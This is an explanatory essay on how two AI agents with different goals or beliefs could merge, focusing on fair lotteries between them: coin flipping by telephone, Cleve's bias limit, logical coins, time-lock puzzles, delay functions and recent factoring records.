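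The idea that probabilities measure caring is older than this use of it. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considered several accounts of probability and leaned towards one in which all possible worlds are real and a probability is how much you care about each. His main reason was that any prior seems arbitrary, and we are more willing to accept arbitrary values than arbitrary beliefs. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, by a forum writer called Coscott, explains that if you care nine times as much about the worlds where a coin lands heads, you would rather have a dollar if it lands heads than a dollar if it lands tails, but you don't necessarily hope for heads.

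One reader of Dai's post objected that if beliefs are a kind of preference, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, and everybody might as well believe whatever is most pleasant. Dai replied that people do care about worlds that don't suit them, and still need to reason well to get what they want. Matolcsi (2026) has a similar worry in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. If somebody says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, we don't treat this like a preference for vanilla ice cream.

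Coscott answered by separating basic beliefs from those derived from them. Your belief that a coin is fair may rest on a more basic belief that coins tend to behave as they have in the past. If you made a mistake in deriving the first from the second, you are wrong by your own standards. Only the most basic beliefs can't be corrected this way. So if B's forecast comes from an arithmetic mistake, B would want the mistake corrected before the merger. Writing the forecast into B's utility function would make the mistake permanent. Coscott's scheme leaves out uncertainty about mathematics.

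A also can't always tell whether it disagrees with the other agent about facts or about values. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* compares two donors to research on AI alignment. One thinks the research has a 10% chance of working and would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The other says 0.001% and 100 trillion. Both value the research at a billion lives and will fund it equally, so their donations don't reveal which is more optimistic. Bets have the same limitation. Matolcsi points out that someone who expects hyperinflation may still not want a bet that pays in dollars if it happens.

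Whether A and B disagree about facts or goals doesn't affect the choice of the joint agent's policy, because the formula depends only on the products of probability and utility. The distinction matters before the merger, because evidence can change a belief but usually can't change a basic goal. If A and B treat their disagreement about rain as a difference in taste, they may never look at the clouds together. They should first learn all they can from each other, and can then treat any remaining disagreement as a difference in taste when calculating what the joint agent should do.

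### Agents with the same goal

Disagreements about the facts can prevent cooperation even between agents that want the same thing. *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2009 forum post by MBlume, describes two doctors who both want to save their village from an epidemic. One is over 99% sure it is malaria, and the other is over 99% sure it is bird flu. They choose medicine in separate rooms. The first can take either 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 of bird flu medicine, and the second can take either 5,000 units of bird flu medicine or 10,000 of malaria medicine. Whichever doctor is right, the village gets 5,000 useful units if each takes the medicine they believe in, and 10,000 if each takes the medicine the other believes in.

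Yet each doctor seems to do better by taking the 5,000 units, whatever the other does. This makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people with the same goal. A joint agent with equal weights would solve it. By the doctors' own beliefs, 10,000 units of each medicine is worth about 20,000 in total, compared with 15,000 for taking only one kind and 10,000 for letting each doctor choose alone. MBlume thought at least one doctor must be reasoning badly, but one reader showed that both could be rational if each had misleading evidence that the other was incompetent.

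In the discussion of Ngo's post *distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo and Dai disagreed about how easily agents with the same values can coordinate. Dai expected it to be much easier for them because they have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo replied that sharing values isn't the same as trusting each other, and gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together. Dai answered that such citizens are mostly selfish and would each rather let others take the risk, whereas he meant two AIs with the same utility function and the same prior. Ngo accepted that the example was imperfect but maintained that even two agents with identical goals may not be sure that their goals are identical, so each may prefer to keep its resources.

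Suppose A meets an agent that looks like an exact copy of A and could make 10% more paperclips from A's metal than A can. If the other agent is really a disguised staple maximiser, it will make none. A should hand over the metal only if the chance that the other agent is a true copy is above 1/1.1, about 91%. At 80%, A will keep its metal, and a true copy with similar doubts about A will keep its own.

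*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) studies players who are unsure whether their partners are honest. If both players think honesty is unlikely, each becomes less willing to cooperate as the other becomes more willing, because there is more to gain by cheating. If both think honesty is likely, each becomes more willing as the other does. As a result, differences between the players' beliefs push them towards cheating when trust is low and towards cooperation when it is high.

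Dai's assumption of a common prior doesn't fully answer Ngo, because A and its copy could start with the same prior and still lack evidence about each other. A can get around this by proposing that they build a joint agent that wants only paperclips and give it everything they own. A true copy loses nothing by agreeing, while a staple maximiser gives up every staple it could have made. A therefore doesn't need to know what the other agent wants, as long as it can check the joint agent's design and make sure the other has kept nothing back.

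## Drawing lots without a trusted third party

Suppose A and B have agreed to let a lottery choose between their goals. If A tosses a coin in private and announces that paperclips won, B has no reason to believe it. They need a draw that follows the agreed odds and that neither can predict or steer, and both must be able to see the result.

### Adding two numbers

A and B can each pick a whole number from 0 to 99 and add the two modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of the sum. If A picks 37 and B picks 85, the sum is 122 and the result is 22. In a fair lottery, results from 0 to 49 could mean paperclips and results from 50 to 99 could mean staples.

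A can make this lottery fair without trusting B. Suppose B has picked 85, and A picks each number with a probability of 1/100. As A's number goes from 0 to 99, the result goes from 85 to 99 and then from 0 to 84, so each result occurs exactly once and has a probability of 1/100. The same is true for any other number B could have picked, so it doesn't matter how B chose, as long as its choice doesn't depend on A's. The argument works for any n in place of 100, and B can make the lottery fair in the same way without trusting A.

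For odds of 60 to 40, A and B can let results from 0 to 59 mean paperclips. For finer odds, such as 34.5%, they can pick numbers below 1,000. If their method only produces fair coin flips, seven flips give a number from 0 to 127, and they can start again whenever it is 100 or more, which happens 22% of the time.

In a forum discussion of programs that can read each other's code, one participant pointed out that this scheme needs no cryptography. This holds if both agents choose at the same moment. But if A announces 37 first, B can pick 13 to make the result 50. Agents that exchange messages over a distance can't easily ensure that neither waits for the other's number before choosing.

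### Coin flipping by telephone

With a cryptographic commitment, the agents don't have to reveal their numbers at the same time. A sends its number in a sealed message, B replies with its own number unsealed, and A then opens the message. B can't base its number on A's, because A's is still sealed when B chooses, and the commitment prevents A from changing its number after seeing B's.

Blum (1981) described the first scheme of this kind in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. In the simplest version, they agree on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob the function's value for x. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. Alice then reveals x, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that she hasn't changed it.

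The weakness of this version is that a function can be hard to reverse and still give away whether x is odd. Blum warned that functions which give away nothing of this sort might not exist, so he designed a second version that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. With numbers far too small to be secure, it works like this:

1. Bob picks two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 7 and 11, and sends Alice their product, 77.
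2. Alice picks a random number that shares no factor with 77, such as 10. She squares it, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 23.
3. Four numbers below 77 would have given this remainder: 10, 67, 32 and 45. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol gives +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Bob guesses which symbol Alice's number has.
4. Alice reveals the 10. Bob checks that it gives 23 and works out its symbol. If he guessed correctly, the coin has landed heads.

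Bob can't do better than chance however much computing power he has, because 23 fits both symbols equally well. Alice can cheat only if she knows a number with the other symbol, such as 45. Knowing both numbers would let her factor 77, because 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with it, but she can't factor a product of large enough primes.

Bob might try to cheat by sending a product for which all the possible numbers have the same symbol. To rule this out, Alice can have him send her 80 squares and then demand a root with a randomly chosen symbol for each. If no roots with the other symbol exist, Bob has a 1 in 2^80 chance of passing.

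Blum proposed using 160-digit products and judged that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers couldn't factor one in five years. Numbers of that length are no longer safe, so A and B would need longer ones. Only Alice gains by factoring the product, so if B may be much better at computing than A, A should play Alice and B should play Bob.

Newer schemes follow the same steps with a different kind of seal. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) relies on the limits of quantum hardware rather than the difficulty of a calculation, and it bounds how much an imperfect seal can affect the odds. If B can tell a sealed 0 from a sealed 1 with an advantage of 2 percentage points, B can shift the odds by at most 1 point. The effect is similarly limited if A can sometimes change the sealed bit.

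It is safer for only one agent to seal its number. If both did, B might send A's sealed message back as its own and later copy the opening too. The two numbers would then be equal, so a lottery where each agent picks 0 or 1 would always give 0.

### The agent that can stop

Alice knows who has won before Bob does, as soon as she hears his guess. If she has lost, she can end the call and claim the line failed. If Bob then tosses a coin of his own and accepts the result, Alice wins 75% of the time, because she wins half of the first flips and half of the replacements. If both the first draw and the replacement favoured her 60 to 40, she would win 84% of the time. In Dai's example, an agent cheated like this in a fair lottery would have done better by going to war.

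Longer protocols can reduce this advantage, but Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that they can't remove it. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agents take turns, and a round consists of one message each way. The number of rounds, r, has a fixed limit.
- Each agent has its own random numbers and the other's messages, but no referee or public source of randomness.
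- Both agents, including a cheat, can do only a feasible amount of computation. Technically, their running time is polynomial.
- If one agent stops, the other must still settle on a result.
- Any shift away from 50% counts as bias, even if it hurts the agent that caused it.

If two agents always get the same result when both are honest, one of them can cheat to shift the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2). If they agree only with probability ½ + ε when both are honest, the minimum shift is ε/(4r + 1).

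The proof uses each agent's default, which is the result it would settle on at a given point if the other went silent. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so if each is fair they match half the time. After the last message they always match. An r-round protocol has 2r messages, so the chance of a match must rise by an average of 1/(4r) per message. Wherever it rises, one agent's default already predicts the final result better than the other's does. That agent can check its default, then continue for one more message if it favours that result or stop at once if it doesn't. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such ways of stopping and shows that their average bias is at least the stated minimum, so at least one of them must reach it. None of them involves breaking a code, so stronger cryptography of the usual kind doesn't help.

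A simple way to use more rounds is to flip Blum's coin many times and take the majority result. If one agent stops, the other replaces the current flip and all later ones with its own. Stopping can change the result only when the remaining flips are almost evenly divided, which becomes rarer as their number grows. The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds. For more than twenty years, nobody knew how to do better.

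*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2016) closes most of the gap with a protocol that hides which round reveals the result. We assume for now that an honest dealer prepares the game and secretly picks one of the r rounds. In each earlier round, A and B each receive a random bit unrelated to the result. From the secret round onwards, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one agent stops, the other uses the bit it received in the previous round.

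An agent that cheats by stopping before the secret round learns nothing about the bit the other agent will use. If it stops after that round, the other agent already has the result. It gains only by stopping in the secret round, which it can't recognise, so its chance of doing so is at most 1/r. Even then, the other agent uses its earlier bit, which is the one the cheat wanted half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). The full protocol also randomises which agent sees the result first, which halves the bound to 1/(4r).

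A and B can replace the dealer by computing the list of bits together in scrambled form. Each gets one half of every bit, which is meaningless without the other half. They then exchange halves round by round, with tags that expose a forgery. An agent that stops while the list is being prepared learns nothing useful. Preparing the list requires oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver collect one of two messages without the sender finding out which. Moran and colleagues left open whether one-way functions, which are enough for Blum's coin, would also be enough here.

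The table shows roughly how many percentage points a cheat can move a fair coin from 50%. The last column assumes that the cheat stops at the first flip it loses.

| Rounds | Cleve's minimum | Moran and colleagues | Majority of Blum's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.4 |

For odds of 60 to 40, the protocol of Moran and colleagues has a slightly smaller bias, about 0.24/r instead of 0.25/r.

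In Dai's example, even the majority method with 100 rounds keeps the odds of a fair lottery well inside the range that both agents prefer to war, so Cleve's theorem is not a serious obstacle to a merger. Computing power is a bigger concern for A and B. Richard Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a cheat with unlimited computing power can bias the result by order 1/√r just by stopping at the right time. *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (2019) extends this to uneven odds. If such a cheat can also send whatever messages it likes, then in any protocol that uses ordinary messages, one of the two agents can force a particular result.

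Some recent protocols avoid Cleve's limit by using delay functions, which keep even the agents from learning the result too soon. *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, 2024) proves that any protocol that avoids the limit implies a weak form of delay function. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows that delay functions are also sufficient, even if all but one of the participants cheat.

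### Making it useless to stop

A and B can avoid most of this trouble by agreeing that whoever stops loses. An agent that has already lost then gains nothing by stopping, and one that has won would forfeit its win. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, point out that Blum's original aim was only to prevent an agent from biasing the result in its own favour. Two agents can achieve this with one-way functions alone. This doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because A can still bias the result by stopping on purpose so that B wins, though a paperclip maximiser has no reason to do so.

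The rule requires the agents to know which result each of them wants, and somebody to establish who stopped. If B can block A's last message, B can claim that A has forfeited. Chung and colleagues imagine the participants posting their messages on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that shows who failed to post. Blum had the participants sign their messages, so that a judge could settle disputes and force either of them to finish. Both solutions require A and B to trust an outsider.

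Finally, somebody has to enforce the forfeit. Before the handover, an agent that loses will fight. After the handover, the machine that holds everyone's resources can enforce the rule, and if the agents send their messages directly to this machine, it can also detect which one stopped. When they hand over their factories, they could give the machine the means to open the sealed number, so that neither agent could refuse to open it. Cleve's theorem would then no longer apply, because the machine would be the referee. A and B would instead have to trust that they had built it correctly.

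A lottery between weights allows a penalty for stopping before the draw is finished. If the draw is between weights of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, an agent that stops can be given a weight of 0 instead of the loser's 1. Either agent then does better by losing honestly than by stopping.

Penalties also help when the agents don't want to rely on limits to computing power. If A and B can exchange quantum messages and want opposite results, they can in principle make the bias as small as they like, but the number of rounds grows enormously as the bias shrinks. *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping* (Arora, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which the winner gets 1 point and anyone caught cheating loses points. With a penalty of 0.01 points, its protocol uses 24 qubits and keeps a cheat's expected score within 10^−8 of one half, but takes 10^16 rounds. With a penalty of 1 point, 25,180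 rounds are enough to keep the score below about 0.59. That may be practical one day, but the bias is much larger than Moran and colleagues have to accept.

Without quantum messages, the agents need assumptions about computing power even to achieve Blum's weaker aim. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* for nearly every case in which at least half of the participants may cheat. Two agents meet that condition if one of them may cheat.

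Other recent papers cover lotteries closer to what a merger needs. *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Sampling* (Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni, 2024) gives a protocol for arbitrary odds, including lotteries with more than two possible results. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers participants who value several results to different degrees, as A and B do when they draw between pairs of weights. *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets participants keep their preferences secret and gives any group that cheats worse odds than it would have had by being honest. The method needs a certifying authority to confirm what each participant wants, so it doesn't help agents that have nobody to trust.

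Mergers of more than two agents can be harder. If two agents want paperclips and two want staples, Chung and colleagues prove that no protocol can protect one honest agent from the other three, even if the three can cheat only by stopping early. But if fewer than half of the participants cheat, the group can flip a coin that is fair by Cleve's stricter standard.

### Physical and public randomness

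A and B could instead watch a coin land or a radioactive sample decay. Both would learn the result at the same time, so neither would gain by stopping early. But an agent might be fast enough to predict how a coin will land while it is still in the air, or might build a device that only looks random. Each agent has to trust that the other has no such advantage.

The agents could also use a public source of randomness. The table is based largely on a comparison in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira et al., 2026).

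| Source | What A and B have to trust |
|---|---|
| A coin or device that both watch | Neither can predict it or tamper with it |
| Bitcoin blocks, turned into numbers by a fixed formula | The miners who produce the blocks don't select them |
| RANDAO, which combines numbers from Ethereum's participants | The last participant to reveal its number doesn't hold it back |
| Algorand's built-in lottery | The network that runs Algorand |
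| Chainlink, a paid service | The operators who supply the numbers |

A miner can noticeably bias the draw by choosing which blocks to publish. Suppose the next Bitcoin block decides between paperclips and staples, and A secretly controls a fifth of the mining power. Whenever A produces a block that would select staples, it discards the block and waits for the next one. Paperclips then win about 56% of the time. A loses the payment for each block it discards, which may be enough to deter cheating in a small lottery but not in one for the universe.

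RANDAO has the same problem as Blum's telephone call, because the last participant to reveal its number can withhold it if it prefers the result without it. Researchers are still studying how to exploit this, as in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026). MEV is the extra profit participants can make by choosing and ordering transactions. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order in which participants reveal their numbers, so that nobody can plan on being last.

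Ferreira et al. combine the players' sealed numbers with a future block from a Bitcoin-style blockchain. If A and B open their numbers before the block appears, neither knows the result while it can still refuse to open, so neither has a reason to refuse. Ferreira et al. call manipulation infeasible even if all the players conspire. That claim is too strong if a player can influence who produces the block, because that player could wait for the numbers and then select a block that gives the result it wants.

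Each agent also needs a good source of random numbers, because the proof that the modular sum protects A assumes that A's number is uniform and that B can't guess it. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) describes a way to turn a poor source into a nearly perfect one using a remote 98-qubit quantum computer, provided the poor source stays hidden from the adversary. A can safely use this procedure to pick its own number, but if A ran it for both agents, B would have to trust A's source.

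## Lotteries decided by a hard computation

A and B could also let a mathematical fact decide the lottery. They would pick a question that neither has answered, such as whether a far-off digit of pi is even or odd, and agree that the joint agent will make paperclips if the digit is even and staples if it is odd. The answer is already fixed, but to agents that don't know it, it is as uncertain as a coin toss. Forum writers call such a fact a logical coin. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, an early example, replaces the coin toss in a thought experiment with the 10,000th digit of pi.

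The forum posts contain the pieces of this lottery rather than a complete procedure. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) considers two people who are building an AI together and could leave it to work out the weights on their goals once it knows more than they do. In the discussion of that post, one participant used the term "logical lottery" for a digit of pi that decides which of two agents comes out ahead. Another imagined a weak AI writing a more powerful successor that can compute a digit its maker can't, and argued that writing this successor amounts to betting on the digit. Combining these ideas with the rule that both agents hand over their resources before the draw gives the following reconstruction:

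1. A and B agree on the odds and hand over their resources.
2. They choose a question that neither can answer yet, and decide which answers mean paperclips.
3. They build a joint agent whose goal depends on the answer.
4. The joint agent works out the answer and pursues that goal.

### A goal that nobody knows yet

With an ordinary coin, A and B had to finish the draw before the joint agent had a settled goal, because an agent with equal weights would ignore the coin and make staples. A logical coin lets them settle the goal first. They can build an agent that maximises

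e × (A's utility) + (1 − e) × (B's utility),

where e is 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. This is a weighted sum in which one goal has all the weight, although nobody knows which one yet. The joint agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and it never has to prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

The joint agent also has good reason to compute the digit. In Dai's paperclip example, an attempt to make paperclips succeeds with probability 0.98 and an attempt to make staples with probability 0.99. If the joint agent makes staples without computing the digit, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. If it computes the digit first, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.985. So it will do the computation unless doing so would cut its chance of success by about half.

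If the joint agent's goal depended on a physical coin that had yet to land, the agent would have a slight reason to make the coin land on staples, because staples are easier. Using a digit of pi avoids this problem because the agent can't change it, but A and B should define the goal in terms of the digit itself. If they define it as whatever number appears on a certain screen, the agent could tamper with the screen.

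### Choosing a suitable question

For a fair lottery, both agents must think that the answer is equally likely to favour either of them. The question should have nothing to do with either goal. If it concerned the cheapest design for a paperclip factory, A would probably have a better idea of the answer than B. Dai's suggestion of letting an AI work out the weights involves questions of this kind, so it is a poor way to run a lottery, though it may be a good way to find better weights.

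The computation should also have no shortcut that only one agent knows. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a surprising formula that gives binary digits of pi from any position without computing the earlier ones. An agent that knew the formula before anybody else could have reached distant digits with very little memory, and could have split the work among many machines.

Both agents must be able to check the answer, which factoring makes easy. Suppose the joint agent must find the two primes whose product is 2,021. Paperclips win if the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and staples win if it leaves 3. Finding the primes takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 43 × 47 = 2,021. Since 43 leaves a remainder of 3, staples win.

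In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI coding company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public challenge. Scientific American reported that he said almost nothing about his method at first, but anybody could check the factors by multiplying them. A digit of pi is harder to check, because B would have to repeat the whole computation unless it had a faster way to verify a long one.

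Making sure that neither agent knows the answer beforehand is harder. Whoever creates a factoring puzzle by multiplying two primes already knows the answer. People have computed more than 100 trillion digits of pi, so A may already have looked up the trillionth. A can even do much of the work on a factoring puzzle before it meets B or sees the puzzle, if it can guess the puzzle's size. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind improved a method for factoring several numbers of the same size. The method shares the most demanding parts of the work between the numbers, so each further 1,024-bit number takes about a thirtieth of the work it did with earlier techniques.

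### When one side already knows the answer

An agent about to bet on a digit of pi should compute the digit first if it can. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post from a meeting at an AI safety research institute, treats this as sensible. B therefore has to consider whether A has already computed the digit.

Suppose winning the lottery is worth 1 to each agent, losing is worth 0 and war is worth 0.3. The lottery would be decided by a digit that B can't compute, and B thinks there is a probability q that A has secretly computed it. If A knows the digit, it will sign the agreement only if it has won. If A doesn't know the digit, it will always sign, because a 50% chance of winning is better than war.

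So A refuses only when it knows that it has lost, which has a probability of q/2. B wins only when A doesn't know the digit and the digit favours B, which has a probability of (1 − q)/2. Once A has signed, B's chance of winning is therefore

((1 − q)/2) / (1 − q/2) = (1 − q)/(2 − q).

This is more than 0.3 as long as q is below 4/7, or about 57%. If B is more suspicious than that, it should refuse.

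| Probability that A knows the digit | Chance that A signs | B's chance of winning if A signs | Better for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | Sign |
| 25% | 87.5% | 43% | Sign |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | Sign |
| 57% | 71% | 30% | No difference |
| 75% | 62.5% | 20% | Refuse |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | Refuse |

A's willingness to sign is slightly bad news for B, even though it may look like good faith. The less destructive war is, the less suspicion B needs to justify refusing. In general, if war is worth f to B, B should sign only if q is below (1 − 2f)/(1 − f). When f is 0.45, this limit falls to about 18%.

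If B is going to sign, A can cheat by computing the digit first and signing only if it wins. This raises A's expectation from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and lowers B's from 0.5 to 0.15. If B refuses to sign, both agents get 0.3, even if A never computed anything. An honest A would like to prove that it hasn't computed the digit, but that is much harder than proving that it has.

One participant in the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* described a similar effect. An agent may agree to share its winnings before it knows whether it has won, but once it knows it has won, the loser has nothing to offer it. Whether the winner should honour such a deal anyway is a separate problem, which doesn't arise if neither agent can back out.

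### Choosing the question after the handover

A and B can avoid the problem by handing over everything before they choose the question. Then A can't walk away if it finds that it has lost, and its stored answers help it only if it can influence which question is chosen.

Suppose they choose from a numbered list of a million questions, and A secretly knows the answers to 10,000 of them. If A could choose the question, it would win every time. If B chooses at random, there is a 1% chance that A will know the result at once, but A can't use this knowledge, and B's chance of winning is still 50%. Since B may have prepared some answers too, they should choose by adding two numbers again, this time modulo a million.

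A simpler method works if one agent has much more computing power. The stronger agent, say A, names any question, and B then tosses a coin to decide which answers mean paperclips. B has a 50% chance of winning even if A already knows the answer. A is safe as long as B can't work out the answer before assigning the sides, so the weaker agent should assign them. The question has the same role as the sealed number in Blum's coin flip.

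A and B add their numbers to choose a hard question, and the answer decides the lottery. If the sum decided the lottery directly, whoever announced its number second could pick the winner. Sealing the first number would prevent this, but the agent that learned the result first might then refuse to continue. With a hard question, the second agent can see which question its number would select but not who would win, so neither agent has to seal its number or reveal anything afterwards.

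This works only if the second agent can't answer a few candidate questions before announcing its number. So A and B need a question that takes a long time to answer, even for an agent with a lot of hardware.

### Time-lock puzzles

Syverson's *Weakly Secret Bit Commitment* (1998) applies this idea to public lotteries. The ticket numbers determine the winner, but working out the winner takes so long that nobody can finish before ticket sales close. One random ticket is enough to make the result random, just as one honest agent is enough when A and B add their numbers. Goldschlag and Stubblebine's *Publicly verifiable lotteries* also uses a slow calculation. Their lottery needs no outside source of randomness, so the organisers can publish all the information that determines the winners.

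It is hard to make a calculation take a set time. One option is to hide a number by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse, and let the solver try numbers until one fits. Syverson points out that a solver with many processors can divide the search among them, and that any solver may find the number early by luck.

Dividing the work also speeds up factoring. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu's computation used about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, but he had the factors about two weeks after the main computation began. That works out to an average of about 350 GPUs running at once. A richer agent could have used more of them and finished sooner, so factoring is a poor way to enforce a fixed delay.

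A better puzzle consists of steps that each need the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help. Syverson describes the time-lock puzzles of Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, which use repeated squaring. With numbers far too small for real use, we might start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 77, and do this ten times:

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

The answer is 16. The maker of the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can find the answer faster. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024. Modulo 77, the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the maker only has to compute 2^4 = 16. A real puzzle replaces 77 with a number hundreds of digits long. The results then don't repeat within any practical time, and nobody knows a general way to skip the squarings without the factors.

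The maker can use the result to lock the key to an encrypted message, so that sealing the message takes seconds but opening it takes others hours. This would help with Blum's telephone call, where the loser could hang up instead of opening its sealed number. If A seals its number in a time-lock puzzle and then refuses to open it, B can still open it by doing the squarings.

Syverson proposes sealing lottery players' numbers in the same way, with puzzles that the organiser can solve if players don't reveal their numbers. Players have a reason to reveal them promptly, because nobody learns who has won until all the numbers are known. A dishonest player might seal something that isn't a valid number, and nobody would find out until the puzzle was solved. A and B should agree beforehand that an agent that does this loses.

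### Delay functions and the last contributor

The maker of a time-lock puzzle can skip the work of solving it, but for a shared draw it is better if nobody can. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) defines a function that takes a specified number of sequential steps to compute and has a single output that anybody can check quickly. If two outputs could pass the check, whoever finished first could announce the one they preferred. The paper's designs were the first in which computing the output takes exponentially longer than checking it.

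A and B can feed their two numbers into such a function and let the output decide the lottery. If the function uses squaring, neither of them must know the factors of the modulus. If A had supplied the modulus, A would know its factors and could do ten hours of work in an instant. They could generate the modulus together without either learning its factors, or use a long chain of hashes, which has no factors. However, B has to repeat the work to check the chain, although Syverson notes that B can do this somewhat faster with several processors.

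Suppose A and B must announce their numbers within one minute, and B's hardware takes ten hours to compute the function. B announces a random number at the start of the minute. A wants to try different numbers and announce one that makes paperclips win. Ten hours is 600 minutes, so A can't finish even one trial in time unless its hardware is at least 600 times as fast as B's. If A's hardware is slower than that, A has to choose its number without knowing who will win, and B's random number makes the draw fair.

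| A's speed compared with B's | Time A needs for one trial | Can A steer the draw? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 hour | No |
| 100 times | 6 minutes | No |
| 600 times | 1 minute | Barely |
| 1,200 times | 30 seconds | Yes |

The protection disappears abruptly once A's speed advantage exceeds 600, because A can then run many trials side by side, even though adding machines can't speed up a single trial. With two machines, A has a 75% chance of finding a number that makes paperclips win, and with ten it has a 99.9% chance. B should therefore leave a wide margin. A delay of a hundred hours would protect B against a speed advantage of up to 6,000, and four days is a short wait if the universe is at stake.

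A time-lock puzzle that Ronald Rivest published in 1999 gives some idea of how wide the margin should be. He expected it to take 35 years to solve, even allowing for faster computers. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of squaring on an ordinary processor. A team working at about the same time needed only two months, because its specially programmed chips were about 20 times faster. Two artificial agents might differ by much more, especially if one can design its own chips.

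The deadline also needs enforcing. Syverson describes a lottery vendor who cuts the connection to his customers, tries tickets of his own until he finds a set that wins, and claims to have sold them before the deadline. Syverson suggests cancelling the lottery and refunding everyone unless the vendor can show that the full list was public well before anybody could have computed the result.

A and B can apply this rule by signing the pair of numbers as soon as the minute ends. If A is at most 100 times as fast, it needs at least six minutes to learn the result, so they can safely start again with new numbers if a signature hasn't arrived after two minutes. If they waited for an hour, A could compute the result and sign only if it had won, which would bring back the selection problem.

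Even when A can't steer the draw, it may find out who has won long before B does. If the computation takes B ten hours and A is 100 times as fast, A finishes in six minutes and is the only one who knows the result for almost ten hours. If A has lost and still controls its factories, it can use this time to prepare for war. The delay makes the draw fair, but A and B still have to hand over their resources before either can learn the result.

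### How hard the puzzles really are

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that there is no way to skip steps in repeated squaring. A proof that factoring is hard would also prove that P is not equal to NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers rely on these problems because many people have spent decades looking for fast methods without finding one. This is reasonable evidence that nobody knows a fast method, but weaker evidence that a more intelligent agent couldn't find one.

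Public factoring records show how quickly estimates can go out of date. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2020) gives the amount of computing used to set the record that stood until September 2026, when the record was broken twice within a month.

| Number | Size | Date | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | About 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | About 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000 |
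| RSA-896 | 896 bits | Later in September 2026 | Up to 2,048 GPUs at a time |

Lu used the same general algorithm as the team that set the 2020 record. With the help of AI coding agents, he adapted open-source software to run on GPUs, which by his estimate made the most expensive step about ten times cheaper. Root.cz stresses that the gain came from better engineering, not a new mathematical attack. If B had used the older figures to design a puzzle meant to last a year, A might have solved it in five or six weeks.

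Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with help from the AI model Claude. He said his work doesn't affect the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, which are far harder to factor.

A hard problem used for a lottery doesn't have to stay hard for as long as one used for encryption. A bank's messages have to stay secret for years, but the lottery problem only has to stay hard until both agents have committed themselves. If somebody discovers a method for solving it a year later, that can't change who won. The danger for B is that A already has a method that B hasn't heard of.

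Something like this happened in the last week of November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in code-breaking. Rumours spread that an AI lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began an investigation. For several days, only a few people knew what had been broken. B could be in the same position as the German agency, except that A would have no plans to publish.

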